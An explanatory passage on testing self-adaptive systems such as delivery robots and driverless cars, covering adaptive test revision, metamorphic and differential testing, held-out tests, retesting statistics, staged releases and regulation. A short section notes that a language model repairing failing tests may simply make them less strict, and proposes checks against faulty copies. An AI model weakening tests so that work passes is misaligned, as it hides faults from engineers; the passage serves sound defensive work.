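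Progress has also been slow in the wider field. In December 2025, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* found that direct applications of generative AI to testing such systems "remain scarce". According to the paper, the main difficulty is working out how a change in the surroundings affects each test, which requires a record of the requirement that each test checks.

### How a fault can become the expected result

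None of these experiments measured how many faults the tests found. Fredericks and Cheng list their focus on relevance among the limits of their study. A program that revises its tests could score well on relevance while hiding faults.

Suppose a test requires the delivery robot's camera to recognise a dummy pedestrian from 10 metres away, with an allowed variance of 2. A screw in the camera mount works loose, the picture blurs, and the camera can recognise the dummy only from 6 metres. The relevance is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67, so the test fails. But the utility function counts collisions, and the robot hasn't hit anyone, so Proteus treats the failure as a false fail, and Veritas lowers the expected distance to about 6 metres.

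A week later the screw is looser and the distance is 4.5 metres. The score would be 0.54, a clear failure, against the original 10 metres, but against the revised 6 metres it is 1 − 1.5/8 = 0.81, so the test passes. The test results all look fine even though the robot's camera has lost more than half its range.

The original test gave an early warning, which is a good reason to have detailed tests as well as a utility function for the overall goal. Proteus can't use that warning because Fredericks and Cheng assume that every utility function is correct. If a changeable test conflicts with a utility function, Proteus always revises the test.

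The robot's makers could use a better utility function, such as 1 minus the stopping distance divided by the recognition distance. The robot needs 4.5 metres to stop on ice at its normal speed, so this gives 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25 in the first week and 0 in the second, when Proteus would make the robot reconfigure. The robot could then slow down in time, but nobody would have learned about the loose screw in the first week.

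The safety tolerance offers more protection, particularly in the version of Veritas that Fredericks describes in his dissertation. There, closeness to the expected value makes up 40% of a test's score, and the other 60% depends on whether the measurement is within the tolerance. A measurement outside the tolerance can score at most 0.4, so it always fails. If the robot's makers had set a minimum of 5 metres, the test would have failed in the second week. Veritas couldn't have hidden the problem by lowering the expected value, although someone would still have had to investigate the failure.

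Everything then depends on whether the engineer chose the tolerance well, and some of Fredericks's own examples are worrying:

| Original test | What Veritas may accept instead | Fault that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum backs away from a baby or pet 0.5 metres away | 0.35 metres, after something blocks a sensor | A dirty or damaged sensor |
| The vacuum keeps at least 10% of its battery power | 5% while it returns to its dock | Bad planning or a worn battery |
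| The network never splits into separate parts | One split | A fault in the software that controls the links |
| The vacuum is moving | A speed of zero | A jammed wheel |

A shorter detection distance might be acceptable if the vacuum can still stop in time. If the last test accepts a speed of zero, it is almost useless because a vacuum that never leaves its dock would pass.

Classing a test as invariant doesn't always solve the problem, because dangers often develop in stages. Fredericks made it an invariant requirement that the vacuum never hits a baby or pet. But Veritas can still weaken the test that checks whether the vacuum backs away in time, and the invariant test fails only after a collision.

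A team could reduce this danger by revising a test only when the managing system selected the change. When the robot lowers its own speed limit, for example, Veritas can revise the expected delivery time. The managing system did not select the drop in the camera's range to 6 metres, so Veritas should leave that test unchanged and report the failure. If fog caused the drop, the team can suspend the test until the fog clears.

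The team should also keep every original expected value and occasionally score the system against it. In the example, a weekly report would show the camera's score against 10 metres falling from 0.67 to 0.54, even though the revised test passed. The engineers would know when to check the camera by reading a log of each revision and its cause.

To find out whether adaptive tests hide more faults than they reveal, a team can insert faults deliberately. Fredericks describes a testing tool called eCAT that makes copies of a program, each with small errors, and scores each test by how many faulty copies it detects. The same method could compare Proteus with a fixed plan. The team might damage the simulated network in 100 different ways, run both plans on each damaged version, and count the faults each plan reports. It should count separately any fault that a test detected at first but then accepted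 because Veritas had revised the test.

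## Tests that do not depend on a fixed expected answer

Veritas could hide a loose camera screw because a program could change the expected distance in the camera test. Some tests instead compare two runs or two versions of a system, or check its current state against a rule. They contain no expected number, so they often stay valid when the system changes its settings.

### Comparing two runs of the same system

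A tester who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees can still test a program that calculates sines. The sine of 400 degrees must be the same, because 400 degrees is 40 degrees plus a full turn. If the program returns 0.64 for one angle and 0.71 for the other, it has a fault. This method, called metamorphic testing, checks how the results of two runs are related.

A metamorphic relation specifies a change to the input and the effect that the change should have on the output. For the delivery robot, a test could work like this:

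1. Run a delivery on a dry pavement and record the robot's speed.
2. Repeat the delivery in light rain, with everything else the same.
3. Compare the speeds. The test fails if the robot drove faster in the rain.

This test stays valid after the robot adapts to ice by lowering its speed limit. A test that expects 1.5 metres per second then gives a false failure, but speeds of 0.8 metres per second in the dry and 0.7 in the rain still satisfy the relation.

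However, a robot that drives at 3 metres per second in the dry and 2.9 in the rain also passes, although both speeds are dangerous, so the team still needs an invariant test of the top speed.

The relation itself can also be wrong. "If a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down" fails for a car waiting at a red light, which can't go any slower. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that writing good relations often takes expertise and manual effort. A program can't check a relation such as "drive more cautiously" until somebody expresses it as a speed, a braking force or a distance.

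Metamorphic testing has still found real problems. Yousefizadeh and colleagues review a 2017 study in which it exposed collisions and perception failures in simulated drones. Fredericks, who built Proteus, has since helped develop a metamorphic tester for drones called DroneMR.

### Comparing the versions before and after a change

Differential testing gives two versions of a system the same inputs and flags every difference in behaviour. The delivery robot's makers could save a copy of its software before a night of training, then run the old and new versions through the same 1,000 simulated streets. If the two behave differently in 120 of them, the engineers can examine those first. They don't need to specify the right speed for any street beforehand.

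The old and retrained versions may behave differently because the training improved the robot. They can still be unsafe when they behave the same way, since they share any flaw that the training didn't change. The comparison also requires an old version that still runs, so a robot that learns continuously on the pavement must save copies of itself.

### Searching for updates that made the driving worse

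A metamorphic relation can help testers judge the differences that differential testing finds. If the old version slows down in rain and the new one speeds up, the new one is worse in that respect. Yousefizadeh and colleagues built CoCoMagic, a program that searches for such cases.

The program first measures how far each version violates a relation. If a car's speed should stay the same in two runs, for example, the violation is the average difference in speed minus a tolerance. The search then looks for the largest gap between the two versions:

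score = | max(new violation, 0) − max(old violation, 0) |

A negative violation value counts as 0 because the version has satisfied the relation. If the old version's violation is 0.2 and the new one's is 1.4, the score is 1.2. If both are 1.4, the score is 0 even though both versions drive badly, so the search finds what an update changed rather than flaws that were already there.

CoCoMagic keeps one collection of traffic situations and another of changes to apply to them, such as rain or an extra pedestrian. It tries situations and changes in pairs and rates each one by its best pairing. Rain that makes no difference on an empty road can stay in the collection if it makes a large difference at a crossing. This is a coevolutionary search because each collection evolves in response to the other.

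Yousefizadeh and colleagues tried it in the CARLA simulator on two versions of Interfuser, the cautious driving system from Sahu and colleagues' experiments. They tested the original and a version trained further on newly collected data, using 11 relations from earlier research. Under five of these, the car should slow down, for instance at night or when the weather changes from sunny to rainy, and under the other six its steering should stay the same.

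They compared CoCoMagic with random selection and with a standard evolutionary search that uses a single collection. Each method had 500 simulations per run and ten runs. For the speed relations, the results were:

| | CoCoMagic | Standard evolutionary search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the differences found | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Average time per run | 7.4 hours | 9.0 hours | 8.9 hours |

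The standard search scored slightly below random selection, so evolution alone doesn't explain CoCoMagic's advantage. CoCoMagic also found distinct differences sooner and in larger numbers. The standard search did better only when the researchers accepted fairly mild differences but required them to be very unlike one another. The standard search and random selection both took longer than CoCoMagic because they proposed more impossible scenes, such as overlapping objects, which the simulator had to reject.

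In one case it found, CoCoMagic added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. The original version slowed and stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Testing the retrained version alone could also have found this behavior, but it wouldn't have shown that the update caused it.

Simulators don't always give the same result twice, so the researchers repeated any test whose first run showed a violation above 0.2 and took the median of three runs. Of 412 apparent differences between the versions, 53 (12.9%) then fell below the threshold or proved invalid. This figure covers only false alarms caused by the simulator's randomness, not those caused by bad relations, and some of the relations are doubtful. Under one, the steering should stay the same when other road users are added, which is reasonable only if none of them gets in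 the way. The figure also leaves out real differences that the first run did not show.

CoCoMagic can keep its search close to about 800 situations recorded in earlier drives. Starting from these situations and penalising departures from them brought the tests 47% closer to the recordings, but CoCoMagic then found 34% fewer distinct differences, and their average score fell by 35%. The recorded drives were also simulated, so "realistic" here means similar to what the system had already encountered in CARLA. A team could accept fewer and lower-scoring differences when checking an update against ordinary traffic, but should probably search more freely when looking for rare dangers.

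CoCoMagic also summarises its findings as rules. One rule is that the retrained version did worse when moving slowly with a pedestrian extremely close on the left, and another is that it did better when moving slowly in very dark conditions. Four industry experts gave ten such rules an average of 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in choosing what to test. The rules' predictions were off by 0.71 on average, which is large compared with typical differences of 1 to 1.5, so engineers should use the rules to decide what to investigate, not as confirmed explanations.

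The study covers one driving system in one simulator, and engineers retrained that system deliberately. A robot that changes itself every night would need the comparison every night. Each run takes more than seven hours on a server with 56 processor cores, so nightly runs are just about possible for a fleet that shares one update, but not for 100 robots that each learn separately.

### A growing pool of tests, and some that stay locked away

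Gabor and colleagues propose scenario coevolution, which applies the same idea to the system and its tests. Each entry in the pool records a situation, what the system did, and whether and how well it met its goal. The team adds harder entries as the system improves. If the system unexpectedly learns something useful, such as how to back out of a dead end, the team adds that to the pool too, so that the team will notice if later training erases the skill.

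Gabor and colleagues formally define one scenario as at least as hard as another if it requires at least as good a result. The two scenarios don't have to be alike, so a demanding fog test could formally take the place of an easier test that uses false satellite signals. A team can avoid this problem by keeping its old scenarios, but if it has to shorten its pool, it should replace a test only with a harder one of the same kind.

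Once the system has trained on the pool, its results there are poor evidence of how it will do elsewhere, as with Langford's truck controller. Gabor and colleagues therefore want separate tests for the final check. The delivery robot's makers could arrange this in four steps:

1. Before training starts, give a separate group of testers the requirements but not the pool.
2. Have them write and lock away a set of reserved tests, preferably with a different simulator or on a real track.
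3. Train the robot on the pool until it stops improving.
4. Run the reserved tests once, and compare the pass rate with that on the pool.

If the robot passes 98% of the tests in the pool it trained on and 81% of the reserved tests, it has probably learned the pool's peculiarities. The reserved tests may also be harder, which the makers can check by running both sets on a version of the robot that has trained on neither.

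Running the reserved tests only once matters because picking the best of several results can overstate how good a system is. Suppose the makers train 20 versions, each of which would pass 90% of such tests in the long run, and run them all on the same 50 reserved tests. If the results are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one version passes 48 or more. The makers would choose that version and report a pass rate of at least 96%, although it is no better than the rest. They need new reserved tests to find out how good the chosen version is.

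A robot that keeps learning in use keeps needing new reserved tests, but Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that independent data is usually very limited. They recommend tracking what has influenced each set of tests. For instance, if a reserved test fails and the engineers fix the cause, the test moves into the pool and somebody has to write another to replace it.

The reserved tests are the better supported half of the method, because results such as Langford's show why they are needed. They are useful even if the pool never evolves.

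### Choosing tests from a live model

Testers also need to know which tests make sense in the system's current configuration, which they can't learn by comparing runs or versions. In *Toward Adaptive, Self-Aware Test Automation*, Eberhardinger, Habermaier and Reif (2017) solve this with a model that a program updates while the system runs. Their example is Znn.com, a mock news website that researchers often use to try out ideas for adaptive systems. When too many readers arrive, the site can add servers or switch from multimedia to plain text, and it can later reverse either change.

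Their test program repeats four steps:

1. **Update the model.** It reads the site's current state, such as the number of servers running.
2. **Choose a test.** Each test includes a rule for when it applies. One makes a server stop answering requests, but only when fewer than two servers are active.
3. **Run it.** Simulated readers switch between waiting, requesting text and requesting media, with probabilities based on user surveys, while the program injects the fault.
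4. **Check the result.** The program updates the model again and compares it with constraints that define correct behaviour.

With the second step, testers don't have to predict when a fault will matter. If the site normally runs five servers at noon and one at three in the morning, a suite that runs every day at noon would never test the fault with a single server. The live model activates the test whenever the pool shrinks.

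Eberhardinger and colleagues found that their fault tests became active in many more situations than they had expected. They did not have to change the tests when they extended or replaced the site's adaptation strategy. They also found several failures in the site's software. But the demonstration was small. The site and the test program ran on one computer, and the servers delivered no real content. They didn't compare the method with another or count the faults it missed.

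The checks also allow brief failures, because the program examines only a snapshot after each step. Eberhardinger and colleagues accept a temporary failure if the system recovers by reconfiguring itself. Someone reading the news will hardly notice an extra second's wait, but a delivery robot that exceeds its speed limit for a second at a crossing could hit somebody. To catch this, the program would have to record the robot's highest speed since the last snapshot as well as its current speed.

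The program can only choose the right tests if the model is accurate. If the robot's software reports that the camera is on when it has crashed, the program will choose camera tests, which will probably fail and reveal the mismatch. The reverse error is more dangerous because if the model wrongly shows the camera as off, the program skips the camera tests and nobody sees a failure.

### Testing in real use

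Testing a system where it operates is the surest way to test it in its current state and surroundings. In *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field*, Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino reviewed 19 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which the tests themselves adapt, including the work on Proteus and Veritas. They also surveyed 19 of the studies' authors and interviewed five of them.

The review distinguishes three kinds of field-based testing. The delivery robot's makers could test a robot while it works, test a separate copy of its software in the same surroundings, or use recordings from the field for tests in the laboratory. In 15 of the 19 studies, the researchers tested the live system. Many of these systems were web services or other software, where a failed test does less damage than a failed robot test on a busy pavement.

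All 19 approaches adapt something, but only one adapts the test oracle. None uses metamorphic relations. This surprised Silva and colleagues, because such relations would often remain valid without adaptation. About half of the approaches also rely on people, for example to start tests or judge the results.

Testing a live system can harm its users. A test order can end up in the real database, and an emergency-stop test can make a cyclist swerve. Researchers studying phone apps kept the test session in a separate profile from the user's. A robot's makers can't isolate a braking test in the same way, because the test uses the same wheels as normal operation, but they could restrict such tests to an empty depot.

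The makers could also run a copy of the new software on the robot's live sensor data without letting it control the motors. This protects pedestrians, but it has the same weakness as a test on a recording, because the copy's decisions never affect the data it receives next.

Privacy has received less attention. One of the studies warned that tests could alter important data or share it with unauthorised people, but Silva and colleagues report that the studies did not explicitly raise security and privacy as challenges. Both are clearly challenges for a robot with cameras. If 100 robots each run 20 tests a day and save ten seconds of video per test, the company collects more than five and a half hours of street footage daily, including faces and front doors. A team could keep only the measurements that a test needs, such as the distance to each pedestrian, and delete the images, but it could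 not then check whether the detector had missed someone.

The effect on performance varied widely. In one study, monitoring slowed a phone by a negligible amount, while in another, users had to wait longer and the researchers couldn't prevent the delay. Long sequences of tests are the most likely to slow a system down. Makers can schedule them for quiet periods, but a robot waiting at its depot isn't exposed to the conditions that make field testing worthwhile.

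One of the surveyed experts warned that "the more objects changed at once, the riskier the adaptation itself". If a program alters the test situations, the expected results and the schedule on the same day as the robot retrains, nobody can tell which change turned a fail into a pass. It is safer to change only the tests or only the system at any one time.

### Letting a language model repair the tests

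A language model can read a requirement, a failed test and a log of what the system changed, and suggest a new version of the test. This goes further than Veritas, because the model could rewrite the situation being tested as well as the number. For example, after the delivery robot switches to radar, the model might replace a test of a dirty lens with one of a dirty radar cover.

There is little evidence of how well this works for systems that adapt themselves, as the 2025 roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* pointed out. The language model in *SaFliTe* helped find new failures in drones, which is a different task from deciding whether an old test is still right.

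The main danger is that the easiest way to fix a failing test is to make it less strict. Repeated rewriting may also remove unusual cases, such as the child behind a heap of snow, much as it removed experts' knowledge in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

A team can guard against both by confirming that the repaired test passes on a version of the robot that engineers have checked by hand and fails on a copy with a deliberate fault, such as a blurred camera. If the original test detected the fault and the repaired one doesn't, the team should reject the repair. The language model should not see the faulty copies beforehand, for the same reason that the robot should not train on the reserved tests.

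### Which method suits which change

No single method covers every kind of adaptation, but the kind of change suggests where to start:

| What changed | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter, such as a lower speed limit | Metamorphic relations between runs | Invariant tests of speed and stopping distance |
| The structure, such as radar in place of the camera | A live model that selects tests for the parts in use | A differential test of both detectors on the same scenes |
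| Learned behaviour, after a night of training | A differential test against a saved copy, judged by metamorphic relations | Reserved tests |
| The attackers' methods | An evolving pool of manipulated inputs | Kinds of attack withheld from the detector's makers |

When the managing system changes a parameter, updating the expected value may be enough if simple arithmetic gives the new one, as it does for delivery time. Relations are more useful when nobody can calculate the right answer, such as how much the robot should slow down for a crowd.

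After a structural change, finding out which tests still apply is more urgent than adjusting their numbers. With only 12 configurations, the makers can list the applicable tests by hand. A live model becomes worthwhile when there are too many configurations to do this.

Relearned behaviour needs the most testing because the change can show up anywhere. Comparing the robot with a saved copy of its earlier version helps find what changed, and the reserved tests check whether it has improved in situations it didn't train on. If the team has resources for only one of these, the saved copy is the better choice because it takes fewer resources and also lets the robot go back to its old behaviour.

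Testers can use a metamorphic relation to specify the effect that a new attack must not have. For example, if they repeat a delivery with false data from one sensor, the robot should stay within half a metre of its original path. The relation applies however an attacker produces the false data, but testers still have to choose which false data to try.

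## How much must be tested again after a change

Makers of autonomous vehicles often support a safety claim with a long record of driving without failures. When they change the software, that record covers only the old version. Repeating all the driving after every change would be safest, but few makers could afford it, so they have to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

### A change at mile 2 million

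We can treat miles without a failure like hours without a new hazardous scenario. If a car fails at a steady rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). After n failure-free miles, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, so showing a rate below one failure per million miles takes about 3 million failure-free miles.

Suppose the makers update the software after 2 million miles. The old version's record supports a limit of 1.5 failures per million miles, but the new version has no record yet. If the new version completes the remaining million miles without a failure, its record supports a limit of only 3 per million.

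Adding the old and new versions' records together does not justify a claim of one failure per million miles. A new version that fails at that rate has a 37% chance of getting through its million miles without a failure, and the method is supposed to keep that chance down to 5%.

The strict answer is to start again from zero, which brings the total to 5 million miles. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. A fleet that drives a million miles a month and is updated monthly would never collect 3 million miles on any version. Salako and colleagues find the rule too harsh because a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability.

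### Carrying old miles over to a new version

The 95% in these calculations means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It isn't the probability that the car is safe. To find that probability, we need a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a belief about the failure rate before the test and updates it with the results.

The starting belief is hard to choose because a complete one assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so much detail. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and their colleagues therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a few statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure", and the method uses the least favourable starting belief that fits them.

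*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far a driverless car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as American drivers in 2013, when there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, 69 million miles are enough.

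In the least favourable case, the assessor assigns the other 10% of the probability to a car that only just misses the target. That car would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, while the much safer car would almost always do so. A clean record therefore roughly doubles the odds in the car's favour, from 9:1 to 19:1, or a probability of 95%. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, more than the ordinary method requires.

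Now the makers update the car after those 69 million miles. How much further the new version has to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed in total because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking that the old version was extremely safe, such as checks on its emergency-stop system. For the new version, the calculation includes only the belief that it is no worse than the old one.

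The 20% doubt is also hard to remove. In the least favourable case, the doubt is that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. More safe miles by the old version can't rule this out, because a nearly perfect car would have driven them safely. Beyond a certain point, those miles even make this case more likely, so the new version has to drive further as the old record gets longer.

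The amount of retesting therefore depends mostly on how strongly engineers believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues discuss several grounds for this belief. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, the new system should fail only where the old one did, so the belief can be very strong. If they fix known faults, it should be weaker, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating this doubt from how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse.

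Few makers have the records to justify being 99% sure that an update hasn't made the car worse. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one update in 100 makes it worse, they need 299 updates in a row that didn't, which takes almost six years at one a week. They also have to recognize when an update has made the car worse, which is difficult when failures are rare.

A trend of steady improvement is no substitute for retesting after an update. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can rise over many updates even though some of them reduce it. If the latest update reduces reliability, a forecast based on the trend can't show this until the car fails.

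Another shortcut is to use everything known about the old system's reliability as the starting belief for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that this makes the predictions after testing too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

For example, suppose there was a 90% chance that an old robot failed one emergency stop in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it failed every time. If we assume the same about its replacement, ten successful stops rule out the possibility that it always fails, so we predict a failure rate of 0.1%. But the replacement might instead have a 90% chance of failing at the rate of one stop in 1,000 and a 10% chance of failing at the rate of one in 20. A robot that fails one stop in 20 is better than one that always fails, but it passes ten tests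 60% of the time. The expected failure rate after ten successes is then about 0.4%, four times the prediction.

### When only the surroundings change

Old evidence also loses value when the same vehicle moves to a new city or the season changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through winter and now faces summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

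In one example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because extra winter driving doesn't reduce the doubt about whether summer is safer. Going from 14% to 9% supports the belief that it is, but moving from there to 90% takes judgement. Summer might bring fewer wet roads but more children on bicycles.

For past operation to reduce the testing needed after a change, the new conditions must also be no harder than the old ones. If a delivery robot has worked only in summer, its record can't justify the same reduction in November, because winter conditions may be harder.

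If the team knows how the mix of conditions has changed, it can work out where to add tests. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) divide driving into classes of situations. After t tests of a class without a failure, they estimate its chance of failure as 1/(2 + t), then weight each class by how often it occurs. Their full method also accounts for how severe an accident would be.

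For example, the robot might have passed 898 tests on dry pavements, where it does 90% of its work, and 98 on ice, where it does the rest. The estimate is 0.9/900 + 0.1/100, or 0.2%. In a colder city where 40% of its work is on ice, the estimate rises to 0.47%, although the robot is the same and has never failed a test. Another 200 successful tests on ice bring the estimate back to 0.2%, and the team doesn't have to repeat the original 996.

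This works only while the software stays the same, and Haensel and colleagues require a fresh run for each new version. It also gives no weight to unlisted classes.

### Sampling an adaptive system's worst performance

Adaptive systems change too often for a team to keep a separate record of every configuration. In *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio treat adaptation as part of what the team samples. The team draws whole scenarios at random, lets the system adapt freely in each, and records one measure of performance, such as the longest delay. It then uses the worst value observed as the bound.

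If a share ε of all scenarios would give a worse result, the chance that n random tests miss every one of them is:

β = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With 300 tests and ε = 1%, β is 4.9%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of scenarios are worse than the worst it has seen. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible configurations, so 300 tests are enough whether the system has 12 or 2¹⁰⁵.

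Mandrioli and Maggio tried this on a simulated service that monitors chronically ill patients and passes their requests to whichever providers are working. In the worst of 500 tests, a request needed 2.081 attempts on average. They could claim with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of cases would be no worse. The last 250 tests didn't change the worst value, but they raised the confidence from 99.36%.

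They also compared four ways of adapting a video encoder on 160 sports videos. One strategy had the smallest average loss of picture quality, but another had a smaller worst-case loss.

The method does not limit how bad the remaining 1% can be. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could exceed the bound about once a day, by a minute or an hour. That might be acceptable for punctuality but not for collisions. Reducing the share to one in a million takes about 3 million scenarios, because the formula is the same as for failure-free miles.

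The tests must also be a fair sample of future use. Suppose the team samples 300 deliveries in a mild city and the robot then moves to one with long winters. If no kind of scenario becomes more than five times as common, at most 5% of deliveries will be worse than the worst one sampled, which is a weaker bound than before but still useful. If the new city has freezing fog and the old one had none, the old sample gives no such limit.

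The bound does not hold against an attacker, because someone who finds one of the bad scenarios can repeat it on every delivery. A similar problem arises if the robot keeps learning after the tests, because the sample came from an earlier version of its behaviour.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Even when miles driven before the change no longer count, the team may not need to repeat every test. In change impact analysis, engineers trace a change through the system to the tests whose results it could affect. They need a map that connects each component to the components that use its output, the requirements that depend on it, and the tests of those requirements.

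If the delivery robot gets a new radar detector, the map links the detector to the planner, the brakes and every test in which the robot has to stop for someone, but not to the lock on the grocery compartment. The team might select 40 out of 200 tests to run again.

The map can be wrong, though. The new detector might use so much processor time that the lock opens late, even though neither component uses the other's output. The team should therefore also run the invariant tests and a random sample of the tests it didn't select. If 16 of the 160 unselected tests would now fail, a random sample of 30 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A single unexpected failure is a good reason to correct the map and run the whole suite.

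Impact analysis is least useful after retraining, when the team should repeat every test that involves the retrained network.

### Agreeing on a range of changes beforehand

Developers can avoid some retesting by testing a range of settings before release and preventing the system from leaving that range. For instance, they could allow a delivery robot any speed limit from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. Stopping distance is longest at the highest limit and delays are worst at the lowest, so testing at both covers the worst case for each. Other behaviour may go wrong at intermediate settings or during a switch, so developers also have to test a sample of settings within the range and of changes between them.

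The software that enforces the range has to be separate from the software that adapts. Otherwise a fault in the adapting software, or an attacker who has taken it over, could change the limits as well as the speed.

Small changes can also add up. If the robot retrains every night and the makers accept any version whose stopping distance is at most 1% longer than the previous night's, the distance could be 35% longer after 30 nights. The makers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

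Comparing the latest version directly with the original also has a statistical advantage, according to *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of systems that modify themselves repeatedly. Suppose nine updates each appear to improve a score by 1 point, with a margin of error of 2. Each update could then have lowered the score by 1 point, so adding up the nine lower limits gives a possible loss of 9. That direct comparison might show a gain of 9 points with a margin of 3, so the improvement would be at least 6.

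*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate that limits the expected share of unacceptable updates among those it accepts. If the limit is 5%, a robot that accepts 100 updates could still install up to five bad ones on average. This may be tolerable for route planning, but for braking the makers need a separate test that every update must pass.

### Releasing a new version in stages

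Some doubt remains after all these tests, and even a small doubt can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger who can't tell which kind a newly certified model is accepts a risk of about one in 1,000.

The makers can limit the harm by giving the new version to a few vehicles first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a fleet may then grow. The method finds a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and this horizon lengthens as the vehicles operate safely.

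For example, suppose the makers are 90% sure that an update will never cause a mishap, and we assume the least favourable failure rate for the other 10%. Before any driving, the chance of a mishap could be as high as 10%. After a few robots have driven 1,000 miles safely, the chance of a mishap in the next 1,000 miles is at most 2.6%, because a very dangerous update would probably have failed already. If the makers go from those first 1,000 miles straight to another 10,000, the chance of a mishap can reach 7.3%.

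The horizon is an amount of driving, so a larger fleet uses it up sooner. If the makers have enough evidence for another 10,000 miles, ten robots that each drive 100 miles a week can work for ten weeks, but 100 such robots can work for only one.

A staged release also has to last long enough to include the conditions that matter, such as ice. Attackers have a reason to wait until the whole fleet has the new version, so a first stage without attacks is weak evidence of security. If something goes wrong, the makers can reinstall the old version, unless it has the flaw the update was meant to fix.

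### What the rules require

Rules differ in what obliges a maker to look again at a system:

| Rule | Does it apply to road vehicles? | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Yes | A new threat, or a change that affects the vehicle's security |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Yes | An update that affects approved systems or safe operation |
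| UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 | Yes, if they drive themselves | Monitoring in service adds evidence after approval |
| UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products | Yes, but it is voluntary | Feedback from actual operation |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not directly | A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system |

The two older UN regulations cover vehicles such as cars, lorries and buses in countries that apply them, including the EU members and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to check whether their defences still work against newly discovered threats. A new method of attack can therefore require new tests even if nobody has changed the car.

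Under Regulation 156, vehicle manufacturers must assess and record whether each update affects a system that the authorities have approved, or adds or alters a function. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades the software, so a change that a car makes to itself probably would not count.

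UL 4600 fits continuous change better. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Bishop and colleagues note that makers update this argument with feedback from operation. If the safety case assumes that the robot recognises pedestrians from 10 metres away, but the logs show that it does so only from 6, the makers have to revise the argument or repair the robot.

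The EU AI Act deals most explicitly with systems that keep learning. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and was not foreseen in the first assessment. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and documented do not count as substantial.

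The Act leaves most of its duties for high-risk road vehicle systems to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it adds to those laws. A pavement robot isn't an approved road vehicle, so whether it is high-risk depends on other product law. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

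The exemption for predetermined changes is similar to the agreed range of speeds, and it works best when the changes are as specific. A maker can assess "any speed limit from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second" in advance, but not "the robot will learn to drive better".

These rules help makers decide when to reassess a system, but not how many of the miles driven before a change should still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same criticism of IEC 61508 and of the car industry's ISO 26262. They write that, in practice, assessors tend to reuse all the old evidence or none of it.
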